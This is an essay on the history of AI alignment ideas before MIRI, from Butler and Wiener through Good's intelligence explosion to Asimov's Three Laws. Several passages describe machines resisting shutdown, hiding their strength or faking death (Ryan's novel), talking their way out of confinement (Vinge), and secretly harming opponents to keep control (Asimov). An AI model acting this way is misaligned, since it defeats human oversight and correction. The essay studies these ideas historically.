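# The forerunners of AI alignment and the absence of organisations before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

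## The claim that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came first

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence pursue the goals that its makers or users intend, and also the field that studies it. Accounts of the field's origins usually name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American charity founded in 2000, as its first organisation. By then, people had been writing about the danger of machines taking control for well over a century. In June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Other leading figures in computing repeated the warning in the decades that followed.

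Butler closed his letter by offering the subject, half in jest, "gratis to the members of the Philosophical Society". If the usual account is right, 137 years passed before anyone set up an organisation to work on the problem, nearly fifty of them after Turing. Such a long delay is strange and needs an explanation. The delay was shorter if MIRI was not the first such organisation, which depends a good deal on what one counts.

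### Alignment, Friendly AI and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example illustrates the warnings. Someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as it can. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how the plan that yields the most paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory. The machine follows its instruction exactly, but the result is pointless because nobody is left to use the paperclips.

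Rewording the order helps less than one might hope. Suppose the owner asks for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The machine can never be certain of its count, because its hardware may have failed. Each recount makes success slightly more likely, and covering the planet with counting equipment would make it more likely still. The owner never cared about this extra certainty, but did not say so in the order.

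The alignment problem is how to close the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. Definitions differ on whose meaning matters. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, a machine that faithfully serves a murderer is aligned. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper on research methods in AI safety and ethics, refers more loosely to human intentions.

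Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, has used the term "Friendly AI" since about 2000 for an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. The word "alignment" came into use later, by MIRI's own dating more than a decade after it took up the problem. A search of older writing for either term will therefore find nothing, but that doesn't prove that MIRI came first, because the forerunners described the problem in other words.

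The paperclip story ends in catastrophe rather than a factory accident because the machine is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers connected with MIRI now use a slightly stricter standard. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including military and economic ones. People can switch off an ordinary machine that has a bad goal, but a superintelligent machine could foresee the attempt, and it would have a reason to stop it because it can't make paperclips once it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

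### What MIRI is, and what it claims

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. Its staff worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and have since mainly warned the public and advised governments. MIRI (2025) told donors it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

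MIRI describes itself on its website as the first organisation "to advocate for and work on ASI alignment as a technical problem", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. This claim is narrower than the popular version. It could still be true if an older group had wanted thinking machines outlawed or had treated them as a question for moral philosophers. MIRI claims only to have been among the first to recognise how much superintelligence would matter.

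*Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, gives some outside support to MIRI's claim that it came first. The first organisation it lists is the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, on 27 July 2000. The two dozen earlier entries are all stories, films, articles or books. The compilers tried to cover fiction and scientific speculation before 2000 as fully as they could, and to include the launch of each AI safety organisation, but they could easily have missed a body that never thought of itself as an AI safety organisation. The chronology is also not wholly independent of MIRI, because three of the older entries cite a list of earlier work that MIRI published in 2013.

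Academic writers tend to be more careful about saying who came first. Burden et al. say that formal work on the problem began with the Singularity Institute and call most earlier thought extremely speculative, but this judgement is about ideas and leaves open whether there were earlier organisations. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on defining the field, credits MIRI with influencing the field's development. *Studying People to Study AI* traces the field's early focus on alignment to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but finds older roots in technology ethics and safety engineering, and dates the field's real consolidation to the mid-2010s. A reader could conclude from these works that MIRI came first, or that it came early and mattered. Deciding between these readings requires examining the earlier candidates, with a rule for telling an alignment organisation from something that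 merely resembles one.

### A test with four criteria

An alignment organisation is a lasting body with its own people or money whose stated main purpose is to make advanced AI safe through its goals or design. Taken apart, the definition gives four criteria:

- (a) The body lasts beyond one meeting.
- (b) It has its own people or its own money.
- (c) Advanced AI is its main subject.
- (d) It aims to make the AI itself safe.

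Criteria (a) and (b) distinguish organisations from events such as conferences, which can produce excellent papers but leave nobody responsible for following them up. Criterion (b) is deliberately easy to meet, and a few committed volunteers would be enough. Criterion (c) excludes bodies for which thinking machines were only one of many interests.

Criterion (d) matters most because it separates alignment, which means trying to build a machine so that it does no harm, from other responses to a dangerous machine. Those responses may also be sensible, and they include campaigning to ban the machine, regulating whoever owns it, and preparing society for its arrival.

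Which organisation came first depends heavily on each criterion used. Suppose an imaginary country's archives hold records of five organisations, and no historian disputes the facts about them.

| Year | Body | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | A weekend symposium, with its own grant, on how to design obedient thinking machines; it never meets again | (a) |
| 1968 | A committee on safe thinking machines that stays in a learned society's yearbook for decades, with no budget and no members of its own | (b) |
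| 1979 | A well-endowed institute for dangerous technologies of every kind, with one desk for the design of safe thinking machines | (c) |
| 1986 | A league of paying members that campaigns to outlaw thinking machines | (d) |
| 1994 | Three researchers in a rented office who work full time on giving thinking machines safe goals | none |

Under the full test, the country's first alignment organisation dates from 1994. Dropping criterion (d) makes it the league of 1986. Dropping (c) instead makes it the institute of 1979, and dropping (b) makes it a line in a yearbook. If the organisation doesn't have to last, the date moves back to a single weekend in 1961. The choice of definition can change the date by thirty-three years.

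It is fair to object that this test favours MIRI, because criterion (d) comes close to describing what MIRI is known for. *What Is AI Safety?* contrasts definitions of the field that put catastrophic and existential risks first with a wider one that covers accidents, misuse and any other harm from AI systems. On the wider definition, a group that worried about computers in weapons systems might well qualify, and the date of the first organisation would move back. But such a group would be responding to a different warning from Butler's and Turing's, which concerned machines that surpass their makers, and the delay in acting on their warning is what needs explaining. The objection is still a good reason to record which criteria each earlier candidate fails, since a body that fails only one is a much closer rival than one that fails three. Criterion (d) also favours MIRI less than it seems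 to, because by MIRI's own account its founders first meant to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and turned to alignment at some point between 2000 and 2003.

### What such an organisation needs

Founding an institute takes more than a good warning. In 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a theory of how scientific and intellectual movements arise, meaning collective efforts to pursue a line of research against resistance from colleagues. Luke Muehlhauser set out the theory's four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview he conducted while running MIRI. A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing are unhappy with the direction of their field. It does better if it can get funding, jobs and prestige, and if it has places where its members regularly meet possible recruits. Its members also have to frame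 their ideas in a way that connects with what others in the field already care about. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is common and largely mistaken. In his view, ideas win when their champions organise support for them.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on explanation in the social sciences, objects that "general theory" is too grand a name, because the theory offers some generalisations about favourable conditions but little on how particular institutions and networks produced change in particular cases. Muehlhauser also presented the propositions as a starting point. They are better treated as a reasonable checklist than as a law, and with some adaptation they suggest four things that an alignment organisation needs.

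It needs a danger described clearly enough for a stranger to understand and repeat. It also needs a problem that people can work on, which Frickel and Gross's propositions leave out. For example, "the machine may resist being switched off" describes a danger. Burden et al. report that Soares and colleagues turned it into a problem by asking what value a machine should place on its own shutdown. If the value is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers set the value so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever the result is anything short of the best. Researchers can check that argument, find a flaw in it or look for a design that avoids these outcomes, but they cannot do comparable work on the prediction that machines will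 one day rule the world.

Muehlhauser later moved to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he studied how young fields grow. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) describes cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology as fields that grew very slowly. He suspected that this was partly because they focused early on popular outreach, before they had done much science, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. He did not claim to have studied either case in depth.

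An alignment organisation also needs people, and it can recruit only those who think that advanced AI can be built and that it could go badly wrong. People who think machine intelligence is impossible see nothing to guard against, while those who welcome it have every reason to build it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, argued in 1998 that machines could match human intelligence by 2040, and looked forward to them as the children of our minds. According to Frickel and Gross, it helps a great deal if some of the recruits are already eminent.

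Finally, a field needs money and a way for its people to meet. Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, shows how much the two can achieve together. From the 1960s onward, new procedures such as heart transplants, and later scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised moral questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid, and a group of theologians and philosophers began to study them full time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early funding to the first major institute, the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started a journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimated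 that the early funders spent between $10 million and $20 million over little more than a decade. His impression was that the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he thought it hard to be sure.

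## Warnings about thinking machines from Samuel Butler to Vernor Vinge

Anyone who wanted to found an alignment organisation in the 1960s or 1980s had many warnings to draw on. Between Butler's letter of 1863 and a 1993 essay by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, a series of authors explained why machines might overtake people, how a machine could do great harm while following its orders, and why confining it would probably fail. Their remedies ranged from destroying every machine to putting a single one under the United Nations. The remedies matter as much as the warnings because an institute's staff need something to work on.

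### Butler, Čapek and the first remedies

Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached New Zealand in 1859. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) follows his attempts to apply it to machinery. He noticed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants had, and that engineers kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. If this continued, he thought, people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Life might be comfortable at first, because the machines would still need people to feed, repair and build them. That protection would end once machines could reproduce without help, and Butler pointed out that machines were already making other machines.

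Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, with "no exceptions made, no quarter shown", although he thought it was probably too late to turn back. In a second letter, in 1865, he instead treated machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species. By 1872, in the novel *Erewhon*, he saw them as parasites that people breed ever more carefully because it is profitable. On this view nobody has to intend the takeover, since each maker and buyer gains from the next improvement. This view also explains why his remedy was so drastic. If machines evolve by selection, no designer chooses their goals, so nobody can choose better ones.

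In *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920, the catastrophe begins with a change to the machines' design. The play, which introduced the word "robot" into English, is set in a factory that mass-produces artificial workers without feelings. One of the factory's scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability, and the altered robots come to despise their masters and revolt. The besieged humans have only one thing to bargain with, the secret formula that the robots need to make more of their kind. Taylor and Dorin found that, among the writers they reviewed, only Čapek engaged seriously with the idea that people might control how the machines reproduce.

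American magazine writers soon added the idea of machines that design their successors. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines facing an alien invasion design a superintelligent machine, which sets off further rounds of design. The last machine defeats the invaders, but by then no humans are left. In the 1940s Jack Williamson and Isaac Asimov wrote about machines that follow benevolent rules with unwelcome results.

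### Von Neumann and Turing

John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the modern computer, came to the idea of self-improving machines through the theory of complexity. A factory is normally more complicated than anything it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. Von Neumann argued in 1948 that this holds only up to a certain level of complexity. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he spoke of a "critical size" above which the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes the relevant passages. They concern what machines can do in principle and contain neither a warning nor a remedy, but they do answer an obvious objection to the later warnings, that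 nothing can build something better than itself.

Turing gave the warning two years later, in a lecture on what he called a heretical theory of intelligent machinery. After describing how machines might learn, he said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Butler had expected people to become the inferior race "in the course of ages", whereas Turing thought the change could come quickly. He suggested no remedy either.

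### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued that learning machines had made obsolete the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People had inferred from this belief that they could always step in and correct a machine, so they dismissed Butler.

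His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program gives fixed weights to features such as pieces won and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. Its opponent can learn its habits and exploit them. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of training, such a program could clearly beat the man who wrote it.

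Wiener accepted that people might in principle understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine can act much faster than its operators even if it is no more intelligent than they are. To stop it in time, they need a switch and must also know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Until the operators find out that something is wrong, the machine keeps pursuing the purpose they gave it. People seldom state their purposes completely, so the machine's purpose will probably differ somewhat from theirs. If the action is also irreversible, they cannot correct the difference afterwards. Wiener therefore concluded that they had "better be quite sure" that they have put in the purpose they really desire, and not "merely a colorful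 imitation of it".

He gave two modern cases. In the first, the owner of an automated bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is Bostrom's paperclip story on the scale of one firm, without a superintelligent machine. In the second, a learning machine decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its programmers must train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country is destroyed.

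Wiener also argued by analogy with slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. As machines operated at a higher level, he wrote, Butler's catastrophe would come nearer. This argument is weaker than the one about speed, because a slave has wishes of his own before he is given any orders, and Wiener did not show that a machine would.

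Norbert Wiener saw the danger in the gap between the purpose people give a machine and the purpose they have. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, credits him with this point. As a remedy, he wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and scientists to use their imagination to foresee where new powers might lead. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. His advice is sensible, but it does not tell an engineer how to check whether a purpose is the right one.

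### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program had beaten him, disagreed strongly in a reply that *Science* printed in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel added that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

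Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, set out Samuel's position more fully. Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and even to direct one machine to design a more powerful one. But he thought people would stay on top, because they would first have to show the machines how to do it, and teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the intelligence it imitates. He said his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person could not know. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

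Most of Samuel's argument is compatible with Wiener's. The bottle factory has no will, and nothing comes out of it that its owner did not put in. The owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them. The problem arises with Samuel's subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can write down a goal, and the rules for deriving plans from it, without foreseeing the plans. Samuel's explanation of his own defeat at checkers also supports Wiener, who had said that machines could outperform people through speed and precision without being more intelligent.

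Samuel's objection to the slavery analogy was stronger, because the analogy does seem to require a machine with a will. He was also right that no machine of the time came close to escaping human control. Wiener himself reported that the checkers programs were clumsy at finishing a won game and that chess programs played only like fair amateurs.

Samuel claimed that control grows with understanding. This holds if the builders understand what they have built, but learning programs weaken that assumption. Samuel specified how his program should adjust its weights, and the program then found the weights. The problem is much greater in artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, calls them black boxes, because people can understand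 what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. These networks are also the way to build Samuel's one exception, the machine built like a brain. Wiener had the better argument about how a machine could do harm.

Arthur Samuel never accepted Wiener's warnings. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described the later Wiener as having "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. Yet in the same draft Samuel approved of Wiener's earlier remark that the danger in machines comes from human stupidity and shortcomings built into them, not from any will of their own. A fast machine given a badly chosen purpose is a good example of that danger.

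The dispute reached the wider public. Burck reported that David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had recently warned in *Science* that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make a judgment. They urged caution "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". Burck thought their case was one-sided and answered that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that competitors would soon punish any business that left its decisions to a computer.

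### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a British statistician, had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. His idea of an intelligence explosion appears on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a paper based on a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Barrat instead traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network, and to talks Good gave two years later.

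Most of the paper is about neurons and how partly random networks might learn. At the end Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that is able to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good gave his remedy in one sentence: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." The paper appeared almost a year before Wiener's article.

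He also wanted to give people time to adapt. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had also used, and that the world would then pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. Work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers would lengthen this transition. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

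Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how people might build such a machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and our ancestors had human form for only about the last million. He inferred that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, many times the money would build a machine equal to a baby, and a small percentage more would build one equal to the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

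Good saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would keep the intelligence explosion going, but the improved machine might still be selfish. Good also answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He pointed out that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. This example shows that a machine can pursue an aim, but not how to give a machine the aim of serving people.

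He suggested that there should sooner or later be only one such "oracle" for government, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The best-known version came in 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The argument itself takes only a few sentences:

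1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, producing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people will therefore never have to invent anything again, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

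The third step is sound if better designers can always build better machines. Let *f(x)* be the ability of the best machine that a designer of ability *x* can build. People have ability *h*, and the best machine they can build has ability *m* = *f(h)*, where *m* is greater than *h*. If *f* always rises with *x*, then *f(m)* is greater than *f(h)*, which equals *m*, so the machine can build something better than itself.

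The fourth step needs much more, because a series of improvements may still add up to very little. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of ability and build a machine that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115 and 117.5, and no machine in the series ever reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10 percent better than the last, the twenty-fifth passes 1,000. Good's premises do not determine which would happen. His argument also requires each round of design to be quick and affordable, and the machine to be willing to do the work.

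Good had some support for these further premises, though it was mostly guesswork. In a 1962 chapter he had conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it. A note to the chapter raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would become unmanageable, like an overgrown business. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

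People often drop the condition about docility when they quote the fifth step, as Barrat complained. For instance, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* on organism.earth stops at "need ever make". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the full paragraph, in which Good then calls it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction.

The missing condition is important because a machine can surpass people at every intellectual activity without being docile, and nothing in the argument gives any reason to expect that it will be. Barrat takes the wording to mean that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from it. But they can trust its advice only if it is already docile, so somebody has to make it docile first. In 1959 Good had left this job to the makers. By 1965 he was relying on the machine for at least part of it. In 1982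 he went further, writing that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solution after 2,500 years, so one approach to designing an ethical machine might be to build an ultraintelligent one first and ask it to solve them.

Good later doubted that such a machine would save anyone. In 1998 he wrote some biographical notes, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In them he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". His change of mind had more to do with people than with machines. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian computers to settle the rivalry between their countries by joining together, but by 1998 he no longer believed that anything would settle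 it. Nobody read the notes out at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of them from Good's former assistant only after Good's death in 2009, so they can hardly have influenced anyone who set up an organisation in 2000.

### From Good to Vinge

Other writers had seen the problem of competition much earlier. In 1966 Maxwell Cade described a dilemma for any government with a superintelligent adviser. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice poor, but leaving it unrestricted would effectively give it control of the country. Cade expected all the major powers to hand over control eventually, because nations that did so would come to dominate those that didn't. By this argument, careful restriction fails even if every government understands the danger.

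In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer, improves its own intelligence, and starts to protect itself and gather resources. It then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser's timeline treats the novel as an early statement of two ideas that Bostrom later developed: that machines with very different goals will all seek survival and resources, and that a machine may behave harmlessly until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

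Moravec accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but recommended building them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that only a large, fast-growing and competent culture would have a chance of surviving it. His argument resembles Good's opening claim of 1965, except that Moravec's culture did not need to include humans.

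Vinge argued in 1993 that keeping a thinking machine locked up as a precaution is "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely find "helpful advice" to offer that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, a prisoner could spend ten years preparing a reply while the masters waited about five minutes for it.

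Vinge's argument assumes that the machine's masters listen to its advice. If nobody listened, the machine might stay locked up, but there would be no reason to build it. Here Vinge was repeating Cade's dilemma, with a prison in place of a government. He also used the mismatch in speed between humans and machines that had worried Wiener. Wiener's operators failed because they did not notice a mistake in time, whereas Vinge's masters would fail because the machine could outthink them.

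### What was still missing in 1993

By then, many of the main ideas behind today's worries had been published, some in fiction. The table lists each idea with the work its early authors left undone.

| Idea | Early statement | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that improve machines in a rapid chain | Campbell 1932, Good 1959 | An estimate of whether the gains grow or shrink |
| A machine that pursues the wrong purpose | Wiener 1960 | A way to test a purpose before starting the machine |
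| A machine that aims to serve people | Good 1959 | A definition of serving people, and a way to build it in |
| A machine that protects itself and hides its strength | Ryan 1977 | An argument, outside a novel, that many goals lead to this |
| A machine that talks its way out of confinement | Vinge 1993 | A safer way to get useful work from it |

The most serious omission was a method for specifying or checking a machine's goals. Good came close to one in his 1959 paper without seeing the need for it. He wrote that "an organization with an aim" learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching that aim, but he took the aim as given. He also asked how a machine could recognise a better way of classifying things. He pointed to statistical techniques for some cases and called for a measure of simplicity, even a poor one, to help with the rest. He clearly knew how to turn a vague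 goal into something a machine could calculate, but he did not try to do so for the goal of making machines serve people.

Wiener and Good also proposed no way to check a machine's goals, though both had sound reasons to expect this to be difficult. Wiener had warned that people might not understand a machine until long after it had finished its task. In 1962 Good suggested that we tend to say a machine has made a judgment when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. The nearest thing to a method was Good's suggestion of training a machine like a baby, first with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later by talking to it. He meant this as a way to make the machine intelligent, and didn't discuss whether it would also make the machine safe.

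When a reader questioned whether Muehlhauser's timeline was worth the effort, he replied that there had always been a remote chance that the old literature contained a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he had not found one. When another reader objected that he had left out the sceptics, he asked for examples from before 1993. Samuel's reply to Wiener would have been a good example. All the technical work on alignment that *TASRA* cites dates from 2014 or later.

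The forerunners' machines were too primitive to experiment on, which is probably part of the reason they did not do more, but some useful work needed no machine. The argument by Soares and colleagues about what value a machine should place on its own shutdown needs little more than a way to assign numbers to outcomes and compare them. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published such a method in the 1940s. Wiener discussed their theory of games in his 1960 article, but only to point out that machines did not play checkers that way.

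## Asimov's Three Laws and how they fail

Good wanted machines that aim to serve people, but he did not define the aim. The best-known attempt at a definition was already seventeen years old when he wrote, and it came from a magazine story about robots on the planet Mercury. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, listed three rules that engineers build into every robot's brain. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
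2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The ranking of the laws matters as much as their content. A robot first rules out every action that breaks the First Law, then any remaining action that disobeys an order, and considers its own survival last. It will therefore walk into a furnace if ordered to, but will refuse an order to push a person into one.

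Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, at age 20, because he was tired of a stock plot in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes his explanation. Asimov granted that knowledge has dangers, but doubted that the answer was "a retreat from knowledge". He wrote that his robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He worked out the laws with John W. Campbell, the author of *The Last Evolution*, who by then edited *Astounding Science Fiction*.

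Asimov also needed the laws to give him plots, which a safety system that always worked would not have done. He later recalled with relief that they contained "just enough ambiguity" for him to keep writing new stories.

### A robot that runs in circles

In *Runaround*, the engineers Powell and Donovan have just landed on Mercury to reopen a mine. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a robot named Speedy to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and its radio signal shows that it is circling the pool.

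Powell works out why. Each law sets up a potential in the robot's brain, and the strongest one normally determines what the robot does. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers gave it an unusually strong Third Law. Donovan gave his order casually, which made the Second Law potential unusually weak. Gas around the pool can corrode a robot's iron body, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance, the Second and Third Law potentials are equal.

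Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 20. The gas begins four miles out, and from there the Third Law pushes Speedy back with a strength that grows by 10 for each mile it advances. Three miles from the pool the push is only 10, so Speedy keeps going. One mile from the pool it is 30, so Speedy retreats. At two miles the push and the pull are equal. This balance fixes only Speedy's distance from the pool, so Speedy can circle it at two miles forever.

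| Case | Pull of the order | Push of the Third Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual order, expensive robot | 20 | 10 per mile, up to 40 | Circles at two miles |
| Urgent order, expensive robot | 50 | 10 per mile, up to 40 | Reaches the pool |
| Casual order, ordinary robot | 20 | 4 per mile, up to 16 | Reaches the pool |
| Casual order, expensive robot, extra gas | 20 | 10 per mile, plus 10 | Circles at three miles until the extra gas clears |

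The engineers try the last of these by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away, but returns to its old circle as the gas drifts off. Powell realises that strengthening or weakening either potential only moves the point where the two balance.

He then walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for only about twenty minutes, and calls for help. If the First Law pulls Speedy towards him with a strength of 1,000, a difference of 10 or 20 between the other two laws no longer matters. Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

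Speedy's makers had replaced the strict ranking of laws that Powell recites with a set of weights, and had increased the weight on self-protection because the robot was expensive. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone straight to the pool, however casual the order. The First Law did not help at the start either, because Donovan had told Speedy that the men needed selenium and where to find it, but not that they would die without it. His order left out its purpose, which is the mistake Wiener later warned about.

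One of the station's older robots also comes to rescue Powell. He wants Speedy to save him, so he orders the older robot to stay away, but it keeps coming because it thinks he is in danger.

### Protection that nobody can refuse

In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), Asimov applied the same reasoning to the whole world. In 2052 four computers, the Machines, manage the economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that they have begun to make small mistakes that damage people connected with a movement against the Machines. He suspects the movement of sabotage. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. Humanity now depends on them, so losing them would harm humanity, and the First Law requires them to prevent that. They do as little harm to their opponents as they can, and they keep their actions secret because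 the truth would upset people.

Self-protection comes last in the Three Laws, but here it falls under the First. A machine that believes people need it has a reason to resist being switched off, and that reason outranks any order. This horrifies Byerley but not Calvin, who thinks economic forces beyond people's control had always decided their future.

In a 1985 novel by Asimov, robots state the Machines' principle as a "Zeroth Law", which puts the safety of humanity above that of any individual. A human character objects that nobody can point to humanity, or see an injury to it, as they can with a person. The robots adopt the law anyway because they think they can judge such matters better than anyone else. Clarke observes that Asimov's robot takeover differs from those of earlier authors only in needing no force.

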